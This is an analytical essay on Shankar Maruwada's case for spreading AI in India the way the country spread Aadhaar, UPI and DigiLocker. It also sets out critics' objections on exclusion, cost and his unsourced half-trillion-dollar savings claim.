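# Shankar Maruwada's case for building AI on India's digital public infrastructure

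## India's digital public infrastructure and Maruwada's part in it

Shankar Maruwada is the co-founder and chief executive of the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit in Bengaluru, and was on the founding team of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. He argues that the countries that gain most from artificial intelligence will be those that spread it most widely through ordinary work, regardless of who builds the best models. In an essay for Fortune (2025), written with the corporate adviser Angela Chitkara, he gives Aadhaar as an example of how he wants AI to spread. Biometric technology was already old when India adopted it. By their account, the change came from a public authority setting the rules and carrying the risk, while banks and government offices built identity checks into their daily routines.

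### What the term covers

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, for purposes such as identity, payments and document exchange, on which public bodies and private firms can build services. The Indian examples cited most often are Aadhaar, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) and DigiLocker, a store for official documents. Estonia's data exchange X-Road and Brazil's payment system Pix usually count as DPI too.

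The DPI approach is partly a reaction to the way governments normally buy technology. As Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) describe it in *What is the DPI Approach?*, a ministry identifies a need, hires a vendor, receives one large closed system and then depends on that vendor for every small upgrade. Under the DPI approach, the government sets common standards, splits the system into modules that engineers can replace separately, and leaves private firms to compete over the services on top. The essay is advocacy, and Matthan advises India's Ministry of Finance on DPI. Its principles also fit the Indian systems unevenly. It recommends keeping data "at the edges" and out of any central repository, yet Aadhaar depends on a central database of biometrics.

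At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, the G20 countries defined digital public infrastructure (DPI) as digital systems that public and private actors build on open standards to deliver services across a society. But Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, point out that no Indian statute defines DPI or specifies which safeguards come with it. Aadhaar has its own Act and statutory authority, but UPI has neither. A not-for-profit company runs UPI with the state's endorsement, outside the Right to Information Act, so "public" describes the purpose of these systems more reliably than their ownership.

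### How Aadhaar checks an identity

Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number linked to a person's name, other personal details, fingerprints and iris scans. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues the number and keeps the records. Anyone can recite a number, so its usefulness depends on authentication, which checks that the person presenting it is the person in the record. UIDAI's *Operation Model* describes the official steps for authentication.

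To open a bank account using Aadhaar, a customer gives the clerk her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a scanner. Software on the device encrypts the number and print together at the moment of capture and sends them to the bank's server. The bank forwards the request to UIDAI through an intermediary with a secure connection. UIDAI's database uses the number to find a single record and compares the print with that record, so it doesn't have to search the whole population for a match. It then returns a digitally signed answer, usually just yes or no. If the bank has asked for more, it also receives an encrypted copy of the customer's identity details, a process called e-KYC, for "know your customer".

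An iris scan or a one-time PIN sent to the customer's phone can replace the fingerprint, according to UIDAI's *About Authentication*, and the bank must get her consent first unless the Aadhaar Act provides otherwise. The clerk does not have to decide whether her papers look genuine, because UIDAI has taken over that judgment. This feature of Aadhaar matters most to Maruwada's comparison with AI. But governments may make authentication a condition of a subsidy, so a false "no" from UIDAI can deny a poor household its benefits. This is one reason critics dispute Aadhaar's record on exclusion.

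### How UPI moves money

UPI transfers money between accounts at different banks, usually from a phone. The company behind it is the National Payments Corporation of India, and NPCI gives its own role as routing and settling the payments and approving which banks and apps may take part. Singh (2021), in *Unified Payments Interface (UPI)*, follows a payment from a customer of HDFC Bank, who uses the app PhonePe, to someone with an account at Axis Bank. Setu's *UPI 102*, a guide from a payments software firm, fills in how the network finds the right account. Put together, the steps run like this:

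1. The payer enters the recipient's UPI address, say bob@axis, and an amount, and approves the payment. She does not need Bob's account number.
2. NPCI receives the request, sees from the ending "@axis" that Axis Bank looks after the address, and asks Axis to translate it into a real account. This check comes before any money moves, so that a payment cannot leave one account with nowhere to land.
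3. NPCI sends a debit request to HDFC Bank, which takes the money from the payer's account and confirms.
4. After that confirmation NPCI sends a credit request to Axis Bank, which responds in turn.
5. NPCI reports the result to PhonePe, and the payer sees a notification.

The banks still owe each other money at this point. NPCI's *UPI Settlement Process* describes the last stage, which neither the payer nor Bob sees. NPCI uses summary totals to debit or credit the accounts that member banks hold at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

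### How DigiLocker delivers a document

According to Malhotra (2025), in *DigiLocker the digital Vault of India*, DigiLocker began when R. S. Sharma, then the senior civil servant in the government's electronics and IT department, asked his staff why citizens could not keep every official document in a government-backed cloud. The service opened on 1 July 2015.

An employer who wants to see a graduate's school certificate can get it through DigiLocker. The examination board issues the certificate as an electronic record in a standard format, with fields for the issuing agency, document number and date, and places it in the graduate's digital wallet. Each record has a unique link, which the graduate shares instead of a photocopy or scan under DigiLocker's *Technical Specifications*. The employer's software then requests the document from DigiLocker over a secure channel. A guide for other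 countries from DigiLocker (2026) describes this channel as based on OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one service fetch a user's data from another. The terms that DigiLocker (2025) sets for issuers allow access only with the user's explicit consent. They also provide for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. DigiLocker does not guarantee that a document's contents are correct, and the same terms disclaim liability for them, so a certificate with a valid signature can still show the wrong grade if the board recorded it incorrectly.

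### What an open protocol adds

All three systems depend on agreed formats and messages. An open protocol goes further. It is a published set of rules that lets separate systems exchange data or transactions without one owner's permission. Email works this way, so people can write to each other without using the same provider. Massally and colleagues sum up the advice to governments as "protocols, not platforms". On a platform, one company sets the rules and controls access to the customers. With a shared protocol, a start-up and a large bank can serve the same customers and compete on how well they serve them.

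UPI let the payer in the example above pay Bob without knowing which app he uses. With a closed mobile wallet, both would need accounts with the same company, and the largest wallet would tend to win just because it was the largest. A new UPI app can reach everyone on the network from its first day.

UPI is only partly open, though, because NPCI must approve each bank and app that joins. Rajkotwala and Jadhav add that NPCI promotes its own payment app, BHIM, which competes with the apps whose rules NPCI writes. Anyone who cites UPI as a model for AI therefore has to specify whether they mean its common standard or NPCI's control over who can join.

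### How widely Indians use these systems

Maruwada's comparison rests on scale, which official figures support. In a release that UIDAI lists under 19 March 2026, the Indian government counted about 1.34 billion live Aadhaar holders in a country of somewhat more than 1.4 billion people. Maruwada and Chitkara's essay gives a figure of more than 1.4 billion holders, but the government's lower figure is the better one for living users. Deaths probably explain some of the gap, since UIDAI had announced a month before the release that it had deactivated over 25 million numbers belonging to people who had died.

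Use has grown along with enrolment. UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) showed about 178 billion authentications in total by May 2026, with 492 organisations entitled to request them. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) reported that the system was handling around 100 million a day by September, and that UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million.

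UPI carried 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, 21 per cent more than a year earlier, according to NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). They were worth 31.13 trillion rupees, or about 1,260 rupees each on average, so many must be small everyday purchases. In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of all payment transactions in India by number, according to Reserve Bank data in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

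These figures count transactions, and one busy shopkeeper can generate thousands. They show that UPI is the ordinary way to pay in India. They do not measure how many Indians never use it, the number most relevant to a claim about benefiting a whole population.

### From selling soap to selling an identity number

Maruwada's background is in marketing. He studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur and the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, then started out at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, where he worked on brands and consumer behaviour. He went on to co-found Marketics, one of India's first data analytics firms, which its founders later sold to the outsourcing company WNS. This account comes from speaker biographies such as Analytics India Magazine's *Shankar Maruwada* (2025), which are promotional but agree on the main facts.

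Maruwada joined UIDAI's founding team as Head of Demand Generation and Communication, under Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys and the authority's first chairman. He also came up with the name Aadhaar, a Hindi word for foundation or support. His job was to get people to want the number and institutions to ask for it, while others designed the database and the matching software. This work helps explain his later views, since someone who had done it could be expected to think adoption is the hard part of any technology. He may well be right, but he is also assessing a programme whose success is part of his own record.

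In 2015 Maruwada founded EkStep with Nandan Nilekani and the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani. In *The ant and the elephant*, Ramnath calls him a close confidant of Nandan Nilekani and reports Maruwada's view that designing for 100 million users is a different task from designing for 100 and scaling up. The two men use the same terms and often speak at the same events, so it is easy to attribute one's words to the other.

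For its first large project, EkStep led the development of DIKSHA (Digital Infrastructure for Knowledge Sharing), a national school platform where teachers and pupils find lessons, exercises and training courses, often by scanning a code printed in a textbook. EkStep also built the underlying software, Sunbird, which is open source and can be adapted by other organisations. DIKSHA later passed to the government. Maruwada now proposes roughly the same course for AI services, with a non-profit building the shared part and public institutions running it. EkStep published its own history of the period, Jha (2023), in *From Seed to Forest*, under the subtitle "Impacting 200 Million Children". That figure measures reach, which is weak evidence of how much the children learned.

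Maruwada has continued to work with the government since then. According to Early Childhood Matters' *Shankar Maruwada*, he has served on several official committees, including those for DIKSHA and the national school curriculum, and now sits on an expert council on the future of DPI at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

### "AI for DPI" and "DPI for AI"

Two similar phrases now describe the relationship between these systems and AI, but in opposite directions. Larson, Pande and Chatterjee, partners at Boston Consulting Group, define both in *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, an article they wrote for the World Economic Forum in April 2026.

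AI for DPI means using AI to make services that run on DPI easier to reach, use and operate. The Indian example is Bhashini, a government initiative that supplies translation and voice tools and connects to Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker. Someone who cannot read an English form could speak to a service that uses Bhashini in their own language, and the underlying identity check or payment would stay the same.

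DPI for AI means using DPI principles, such as shared standards and consent-based data exchange, to supply the data, computing power and rules that AI needs. Examples include AIKosh, a government platform that offers datasets, models and toolkits to developers, and the state's pool of shared processors. *DPI for AI and AI for DPI*, an article published in August 2026 by the foreign policy think tank Gateway House, puts the pool at more than 38,000 graphics chips from 14 providers, open to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The article credits the two terms in its title to a 2025 journal paper by Amrita Sengupta, Alexandre Costa Barbosa and Mila Samdub. Gateway House is mainly concerned about consent, because people gave their data to these systems to collect a benefit or make a payment, and training an AI model is a different purpose that needs its own legal basis.

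Larson and colleagues concede that the combination is not yet widely used. They blame data scattered across agencies and a habit of funding AI as one pilot after another, which is close to Maruwada's diagnosis.

Neither phrase appears in his essay with Chitkara, and his proposal does not fit neatly under either. In a February 2026 session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026), he said he wanted to create "shared rails that compress learning curves, cost and risk", not a platform, an app or a model. A crop-advice service could run on such rails without using Aadhaar or UPI. He chiefly takes from DPI a method for getting institutions to adopt something, and his case for AI depends on whether that method works there too.

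## Maruwada's argument and how he has made it

Maruwada argued for shared public technology in schools before he argued for it in AI. Between March 2023 and February 2026, he applied much of his earlier reasoning to AI, though some of it changed.

### The school platform

In *Digital Public Goods for Education*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, Maruwada (2023) starts with the remote-learning systems that governments rushed out during the pandemic. UNICEF later found that a third of the nationally developed ones had shut down, gone out of date or lost some of their functions. Maruwada blames proprietary designs that nobody could adapt and governments' dependence on single vendors. He gives three reasons why India's DIKSHA, which runs on EkStep's Sunbird software, stayed in use. Government policy set out how schools should use technology and what protection children needed. Engineers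 followed published design rules, such as using open-source code and modules that fit together. The states shared the platform, so each could build its own courses and services on it.

Maruwada puts policy first, but DIKSHA launched in 2017, before the 2020 National Education Policy he relies on most. Policy may explain why the platform lasted, but it is a weaker explanation of how it began.

The essay calls this kind of infrastructure a public good. Economists use that term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. DIKSHA's free lessons and open code come close to meeting that definition. Maruwada uses the term more loosely, for infrastructure that should help private firms grow, prevent digital monopolies and protect people's rights, though free software can fail to achieve any of those aims.

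The essay barely mentions AI, apart from listing chatbots among DIKSHA's features. AI comes up three months later in *How technology can improve equitable access to education* (2023), a podcast from the accounting and consulting firm EY. There Maruwada describes DIKSHA as "digital highways". Each state links its own textbooks to its own lessons and decides which teachers to train in what. Every use sends back an anonymous signal, so officials can see which topics pupils never open and which districts have fallen behind on training. He compares this to a fitness watch that shows the heartbeat of a whole country's learning.

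On AI, he said the world had entered "the age of reasoning as a commodity". He expected this to change what schools teach and to give more people access to lessons and training. He dwelt on translation. Children who don't speak English tend to avoid technical subjects, and others are taught in a state language that is foreign to them. He wanted AI to let them study all of the material in the language they think in.

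In December 2023 the IMF released a podcast with him, *AI's Leg Up for the Learning Poor*. In its introduction, the IMF presents AI as a welcome partner for teachers in India's more than a million schools and as a remedy for "learning poverty", the World Bank's term for children being unable to read a simple text at age ten. On the EY podcast, the Bank's education specialist Shabnam Sinha had said India's rate was 57 per cent, up from 54 per cent before the pandemic.

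In 2023, Maruwada mostly saw AI as a way to make an existing platform, DIKSHA, more useful. This was in substance "AI for DPI", though he did not use the phrase.

### The Fortune essay, step by step

The essay that Maruwada and Angela Chitkara wrote for Fortune in December 2025 leaves schools behind and addresses company executives. Its subject is diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across organisations and sectors. The argument has five steps:

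1. Adoption is harder than invention, especially for general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity. What now holds AI back is how ready institutions and organisations are to absorb it, since the technology is already capable enough.
2. Biometric technology was not new when Aadhaar began, so its invention cannot explain why Aadhaar spread.
3. UIDAI took on trust and risk for the whole system by setting standards, rules for verification and lines of accountability.
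4. Banks, government agencies and private firms then built identity checks into their daily routines. Individuals did not have to judge for themselves whether the checks were reliable.
5. AI needs the same two steps. Institutions must absorb the uncertainty and risk, and organisations must turn promising uses into work they can repeat at scale.

Maruwada and Chitkara use the same scheme to explain why AI projects stall. A company adds an AI tool to a process it has not changed. Nobody clearly owns the results, so employees have to decide whether each output is safe to use. A few enthusiasts will put up with that, but "the broader majority does not tolerate uncertainty", and the project remains a pilot.

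The essay cites 164 billion authentications and an estimated half-trillion dollars in savings as evidence of Aadhaar's results, though the savings estimate needs separate scrutiny. It supports the case for AI only by analogy with Aadhaar. It names no AI service that has spread in this way and no body that would do for AI what UIDAI did for identity. The lack of a named body is the more serious gap, because the argument depends on somebody accepting the risk.

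### Ding, North and Nilekani

The essay takes its view of history from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country's lead depends less on breakthroughs than on its capacity to absorb technology and use it at scale. Maruwada and Chitkara illustrate this with chemistry. Germany pioneered the chemical industry, but the United States made chemical engineering a discipline and applied it in sectors such as food and automobiles.

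Ding writes about competition between states. A country could win that competition by spreading AI through its firms even if many of its citizens benefited little. His work therefore supports the essay's claim about national productivity better than it supports Maruwada's hope, expressed elsewhere, that AI will reach the poorest.

The essay's distinction between institutions and organisations comes from Douglass North, a Nobel laureate in economics. Institutions are the rules and incentives that shape behaviour, and organisations are the actors that work within them. In Aadhaar's two steps, UIDAI's rules correspond to institutions and the banks' routines to organisations. The match is not quite exact, since UIDAI is itself an organisation that runs the system as well as writing its rules. But the distinction is useful to the argument because it implies that a company cannot fix its AI problem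 alone if nobody has settled the rules on liability.

The essay cites Nandan Nilekani's statement, made two years earlier, that India would be the "use-case capital" for AI, and his view that AI needs India as much as India needs AI. Nilekani helped build Aadhaar, and his prediction adds more authority than evidence to the case. According to Voice&Data, he was more cautious in February 2026, saying that India should aim to become the use-case capital of the world, with a focus on education, healthcare and agriculture.

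He said so in a conversation with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at that month's India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), their central theme was whether AI would reach everyone. Nilekani's list of what diffusion requires is longer than the Fortune essay's. Besides institutions and trust, it includes negotiation and "dealing with incumbents". The Fortune essay describes institutions that set rules and organisations that adopt them, but it doesn't mention incumbents or anyone else who stands to lose and might resist.

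### Back to shared rails

On 20 February, Maruwada spoke on a panel about farming at the same summit. Vikas Chandra Rastogi, Maharashtra's agriculture secretary, asked him how India could "bring DPI into AI". Maruwada's answer, recorded in Digital Watch's machine transcript *AI for agriculture Scaling Intelegence for food and climate resiliance* (2026), is more specific about what AI should copy than the Fortune essay is.

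He began with fertiliser. Fritz Haber discovered how to synthesise ammonia and Carl Bosch turned the method into an industrial process, but the United States then overtook Germany by doing better at getting the product safely to farmers. The Americans created a new engineering discipline and a fertiliser development centre, and held demonstrations for farmers. By his account, China later bought ten large plants and trained 300 million farmers. The story is recognisably the chemistry example from Fortune, retold for an audience that cares about farms. The history is loose, since he places Malthus's warning about famine in Haber's time, when Malthus wrote a century earlier.

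His current example was Mahavistar, Maharashtra's AI advice service for farmers, which EkStep helped build. The specification required that a farmer who cannot read be able to call the service from a basic phone and speak in her own dialect. Meeting it took most of nine months, he said, because the AI was only part of the job. The partners also had to sort out data and train farm extension workers, who bring advice to villages. State officials needed to know whether a model would use up their budget and whether they could switch to another. Once Maharashtra had worked through these issues, the central government could launch its own service, Bharat-Vistar, with more confidence.

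When asked what made this possible, Maruwada pointed to design principles he called "the same as DPI". He compared them to India's railways, where the states share the track and each decides what to send along it. In the digital version, separate systems connect through open protocols such as Beckn, which the transcript renders as "Beacon". The national agricultural research council could put its weather and price data on the network once, and any state could then start using them.

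Private firms would benefit too. Another panellist, Johannes Zutt of the World Bank, had described a Moroccan app that uses a photograph to tell a farmer how much water a tomato plant needs. Approaching Indian farmers one at a time would be expensive for its maker. With shared digital infrastructure, Maruwada said, a state could add the app to a service its farmers already trust.

The talk explains DPI's success differently from the Fortune essay. The essay credits an authority that accepts responsibility, with Aadhaar as the model, while the talk credits open networks and shared costs, which sounds much more like UPI. An open network and an accountable authority can work together, but having one does not guarantee the other. A common protocol can make the tomato app available in every state without establishing who is responsible when a crop dies. Presumably the state would be, since the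 service bears its name, but Maruwada did not say so.

Maruwada has emphasized both shared platforms and institutions, but the job he gives to institutions has changed. The Carnegie essay already put policy ahead of technology, and Talking Digital Public Infrastructure's *India's DPI in Education Journey with Shankar Maruwada*, an interview about DIKSHA, also covered the importance of people and institutions. Two months after the Fortune essay, he was talking about rails again. In 2023, he gave institutions the job of setting rules for building technology and protecting its users. In the Fortune essay, they also carry the risk when people rely on it. Chitkara may have influenced that change, since she advises companies on governance and risk, but a joint essay does not show which author contributed what.

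### The DPI@2047 roadmap

NITI Aayog's *DPI@2047 for Viksit Bharat* (2026), published in April, sets out a long-term plan for DPI. "Viksit Bharat" means "developed India", the government's goal for the centenary of independence in 2047. Maruwada sits on the plan's three-member expert council with Nilekani and Pramod Varma of Networks for Humanity. Two of the five lead contributors are EkStep executives, and the other three work for the consultancy Deloitte.

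NITI Aayog prepared the roadmap in consultation with experts, so its wording can't be attributed to Maruwada just because of his seat, but some of its vocabulary resembles his. The roadmap recommends a "+1 change", meaning a new service that requires users to change their habits only slightly, and the DIKSHA interview had discussed his "+1 thinking".

The roadmap calls AI "the most significant productivity engine in human history" and makes it one of four priorities for the decade to 2035. It wants AI to do three things:

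- **Prediction.** A small manufacturer could use anonymised records of local transactions to see a rise in demand two weeks ahead and increase production.
- **Guidance.** A farmer with a pest or a shopkeeper with a tax form could get an immediate answer suited to the case.
- **Language.** People could use digital services by speaking, whatever their level of literacy.

The roadmap calls for open training data, affordable computing power, models suited to India, trained staff and tools for testing safety. It reports that only 10 to 30 per cent of AI trials worldwide reach production. This partly supports the claim that adoption is the hard part, which the Fortune essay makes without giving a figure.

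The roadmap also draws a lesson from Aadhaar that does not appear in Fortune. It says that if states and districts pool their demand, India can press the global AI companies to develop models jointly with Indian start-ups and universities, much as the Aadhaar programme shaped the market for biometrics. This argument rests on the state's buying power as a very large customer rather than its willingness to carry risk.

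One of the roadmap's lessons is that several arrangements for running digital public infrastructure have worked in India, so anyone who wants to spread AI "the way India spread DPI" still has to choose among them. The government owns Aadhaar, while NPCI operates UPI under the central bank's regulation. The central bank also regulates the Account Aggregator system, which private firms run and people use to share their financial records with lenders.

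### Running on DPI, or spreading like it

Building AI on India's DPI can mean running AI services on Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker. It can also mean spreading AI the way India spread those systems, even if a given AI service never connects to any of them.

Maruwada's statements support the proposal about method. In the Fortune essay, he uses Aadhaar as a precedent but never suggests that AI should run on it. In the summit talk, he applies design principles from digital public infrastructure to AI. He comes closest to the technical proposal when he describes AI translating lessons like those on DIKSHA, in the EY podcast, and farm services using a common pool of data, in the summit talk. Neither passage involves Aadhaar, UPI or DigiLocker.

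Devesh Chaturvedi, the senior civil servant in the national agriculture ministry, advocated the technical proposal more clearly than Maruwada did on the same farming panel. According to a second transcript, Digital Watch's *AI Meets Agriculture Building Food Security and Climate Resilien* (2026), he said officials had created close to 90 million farmer IDs, each linked to a person's land and crops and, where available, a soil test. He said that within three to six months a caller would give her ID (he also mentioned Aadhaar), and with her consent Bharat-Vistar would look up her details and fit its advice to her plot.

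Each farm scheme had acquired its own app and database, leaving farmers with what Maruwada called "digital red tapism". He wanted a single AI service that already had the caller's details, so that farmers would not have to search for the right app.

NITI Aayog leans towards the technical proposal in places, such as where it wants people to prove their eligibility for a benefit through consent-based data sharing and online identity checks. But it defines DPI as "a design approach", so using AI "through the DPI approach" also refers mostly to method.

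The two proposals need different evidence. Chaturvedi's plan succeeds if the link to farmer records works and improves the advice. Maruwada's could succeed without that link. It could also fail even if a service had every caller's soil type on record, if nobody were accountable for the advice it gave.

### Risk and the two races

Near the end of the Fortune essay, Maruwada and Chitkara contrast two races. The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, "has a destination and a winner". They say the race that matters for the economy is diffusion, which depends on learning and has no finish line. They associate the first race with power and the second with productivity, and ask whether the United States can wait until the geopolitical contest is over to take diffusion seriously.

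The contrast is about where economic gains come from. The essay does not discuss whether AGI would be dangerous, or what would happen to diffusion if one country or company built it first. The two races are also less separate than the essay suggests, because whoever spreads AI needs models that someone in the other race has built. The coalition behind the 100 "diffusion pathways" that EkStep wants by 2030 includes Anthropic and Google, according to Voice&Data.

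In his statements, Maruwada chiefly uses "risk" to mean whatever makes a sensible person or institution hesitate to use AI: unreliable output, unclear liability, runaway cost and dependence on one model. Nilekani has a wider worry, and warned at the summit of a white-collar backlash if AI produces little social value.

The two parts of Maruwada's remedy for hesitation are in tension. In Fortune, he said that institutions should absorb uncertainty so that ordinary users do not face it. In the farming talk, he said that engineers perfected older technologies before release, but with AI "you deploy something minimum to start", and the models and data improve with use. The essay includes a milder version of this point, that waiting for perfection is not a strategy. A service that improves with use makes more mistakes with its first users than with later ones, and here the first users are farmers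 with little money to spare.

Soumya Swaminathan, a medical researcher who chairs the M.S. Swaminathan Research Foundation, had raised the point on the same panel just before he spoke. She said that medicine runs clinical trials before recommending a product widely, and asked for similar checks on farm AI, covering bias, side effects and who gets left out. Her main example was women. About three quarters of landholdings are not in a woman's name, so a service trained on official records may give advice that suits a man with a tractor but is useless to a woman working with hand tools.

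Maruwada answered her point about inclusion by saying that Mahavistar's designers had started with the most excluded user. He did not respond to her point about trials. Zutt had already said that without testing in advance, farmers will discover for themselves when the advice is bad, "but at high expense".

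## Objections to the argument and the replies to them

### An AI answer has no record behind it

The trials that Soumya Swaminathan asked for matter more for AI than for Aadhaar or UPI. Those two systems make mistakes, but each has a record to check against, a stored fingerprint or a bank account. The person affected usually notices at once, because the shop turns her away or the money fails to arrive. A farmer who asks an AI service which pesticide to use has no such record, and because a wrong answer sounds just like a right one, she may not find out about the mistake until harvest.

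AI also costs money each time someone uses it, and private companies own the leading models. New America's *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical* (2026) presents an Indian Express op-ed in which Akash Kapur, a senior fellow at New America, and Arvind Narayanan, an author of *AI Snake Oil*, urge governments to draw lessons from DPI without treating it as a blueprint. AI needs a lot of capital while public money is short, so they ask how much taxpayers should underwrite and when public spending would crowd out private investment. They still think infrastructure gives the best return, especially in its cheaper forms, but they also want governments to go beyond the DPI framework and pay for useful things that no private company will pursue.

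On ownership, Anindya Ghose of New York University told a Delhi workshop in June 2026 that a few firms increasingly work at several levels of the industry, from chips and data centres to models and apps. They could bundle these in ways that shut out rivals, according to the workshop report from NCAER (2026), an Indian economic research institute. He added that language models might also help smaller firms compete by reducing their need for huge private datasets.

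Maruwada's reply to the objection about errors is that institutions should carry the risk. In *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, two of his EkStep colleagues, Kapoor and Lall (2026), add that it should be settled for each deployment when a human takes over and who is accountable if the system causes harm. They also say that the farm service Mahavistar gives data sources with its replies. Making a state department responsible for the service's answers gives it a reason to test them, provided it loses something when they are wrong, but does not ensure that they are correct. Neither Maruwada nor his colleagues explain what compensation a farmer could claim for a crop ruined by bad advice.

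The reply to the cost objection is a reconstruction from price data. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost fell much faster: scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. If each of India's 1.34 billion Aadhaar holders asked one such question a day, the daily cost would fall from about 400 million dollars to about 540,000 dollars, or some 200 million dollars a year.

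A real service would cost more than that, because a phone call in dialect also needs speech recognition and somebody has to keep the local data current. Even so, computing cost looks like a weak reason to reject Maruwada's plan, and the cost of upkeep may be a better one. Kunal Walia, a partner at the consultancy Dalberg, noted in December 2026 that philanthropy, technical assistance and government funding had largely paid for the first stage of India's DPI. Fraud and cyberattacks are now pushing up the cost of running it, and he asked "who pays for that", according to webindia123's *Sustainable funding models needed to support India's digital public infrastructure* (2026).

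As for ownership, private firms have already spread AI in India without shared digital infrastructure. At the NCAER workshop, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University said ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users in India. That is roughly 7 per cent of the population, far short of population scale. Collis also said that access achieves little without training and demonstrations, which is close to Maruwada's view.

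Falling prices do not make AI a public good in the economist's sense. Here is how its parts compare with UPI on the two tests (a model's "weights" are the numbers that make it up once training is finished):

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone shut a user out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published protocol or open code | No | Hardly |
| UPI | Very little | Yes, NPCI approves each bank and app |
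| AI model with downloadable weights | No | Hardly, once copies have spread |
| Running AI service | Yes, it occupies processors | Yes, the operator can close an account |

The playbooks and toolkits that EkStep wants to share come close to being true public goods. The running service that a farmer calls does not, because each call uses computing capacity and the provider can turn callers away. Cheaper computing makes the capacity problem less serious, since one more caller costs very little, but the provider can still turn callers away. Governments supply subsidised grain even though it isn't a public good in this sense either, but they have to budget for it and check who qualifies. Aadhaar's record is most disputed on those checks.

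### Who bears the cost when Aadhaar fails

Usha Ramanathan, an Indian lawyer who has campaigned against Aadhaar, argues that its promoters spoke for the poor without knowing them. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, she said campaigners had expected old people, manual workers, women and others to have trouble identifying themselves, and that every one of those problems had appeared. She also blamed the system for the death of a child whose parents could not link Aadhaar to their food rations. By her account, the state gained power and companies gained business, while "it was up to people to make it work". She sees the same pattern in the promise of AI for development.

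Mudliar (2026), in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, draws on fieldwork in rural Rajasthan to describe what households must do to collect rations using fingerprint authentication. Each month someone from the household must scan a fingerprint at the ration shop. If the connection or the server is down, they wait or come back another day, and day labourers lose wages. Farm work wears down fingerprints, and after three failed attempts the wait can last up to a day. Many families therefore send a child. Authentication records that Mudliar obtained under the Right to Information Act show that children from households below the poverty line were over-represented among those scanned, and they miss days of school for these trips. The alternative, a one-time PIN, requires a working phone, a paid-up plan and a number registered with Aadhaar.

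Mudliar explains how these harms arise, but fieldwork in one state cannot show how common they are. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used large randomised and natural experiments to study stricter biometric checks on food rations in Jharkhand. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost benefits at some point during the reforms. Jharkhand had also been cancelling the ration cards of supposed "ghost beneficiaries". The Wire reported that in a sample survey by the poverty research centre J-PAL, close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

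This evidence weakens the comparison with AI at its most important point, which is who bears the risk of an error. UIDAI took on that risk for the bank clerk, but customers at the ration shop still bore the risk of being wrongly rejected. IT for Change's *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025) adds that the Aadhaar rules lack a robust way for them to seek redress.

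The best reply has to be assembled from the work of economists outside EkStep. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar had earlier studied biometric smartcards, a separate system from Aadhaar, in Andhra Pradesh. The cards reduced how much public-works wage and pension money went missing before it reached recipients, and recipients overwhelmingly preferred the cards. Drawing on more than a decade of such research, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend providing offline fallbacks for failed authentication and putting recipients' experience ahead of fiscal savings. On this view, much of the harm comes from how a state uses biometrics, and better rules could prevent it.

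The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors think even the mixed verdict on Jharkhand is too favourable. In Ideas for India, they called the result "pain without gain", while Muralidharan and his colleagues defended their own reading. The smartcards are good evidence that biometric payments can serve poor people well. But Maruwada's precedent is Aadhaar, which the state of Jharkhand imposed without adequate protection.

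How much of this applies to AI depends on the service. A farm helpline that answers anyone who rings cannot exclude people in the way a ration scanner does. But one that first looks up the caller's farmer ID, as the agriculture ministry plans, can turn away or misadvise anyone whose record is missing or wrong. Mudliar found that poor families already have to go from office to office because of misspelt names and wrong birth dates in different databases.

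### The half-trillion-dollar saving

In Fortune, Maruwada and Chitkara cite no source for their claim that Aadhaar has saved half a trillion dollars, and official estimates are about a tenth as large.

*Payment to Beneficiaries Through DBT* (2025), an answer to Parliament from India's Ministry of Finance, puts the government's savings at 4.31 trillion rupees up to March 2024. That is about 48 billion dollars at 90 rupees to the dollar, roughly the rate when the Fortune essay appeared. The ministry attributed the savings to direct benefit transfer (DBT), the payment of welfare straight into bank accounts, and "other governance reforms", so Aadhaar can be credited with only part of the total. Other estimates are lower. The Press Information Bureau's *India's DBT* (2025) reports 3.48 trillion rupees, from an assessment by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation. Business Insider India's *Eight in ten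 new UPI users are coming from Bharat* reports about 34 billion dollars, from the consultancy Redseer.

A saving of half a trillion dollars comes to about 370 dollars for each of the 1.34 billion Aadhaar holders, compared with about 36 dollars using the ministry's figure. It is also about three dollars for each of the 164 billion authentications in the essay. Saving three dollars is believable when a bank opens an account without paperwork, but harder to believe for a monthly ration check.

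Maruwada and Chitkara meant savings "across the economy", which would include costs that banks and other firms avoided. But more than 450 billion dollars of those savings would then have to come from outside the government's estimate, and they show no calculation.

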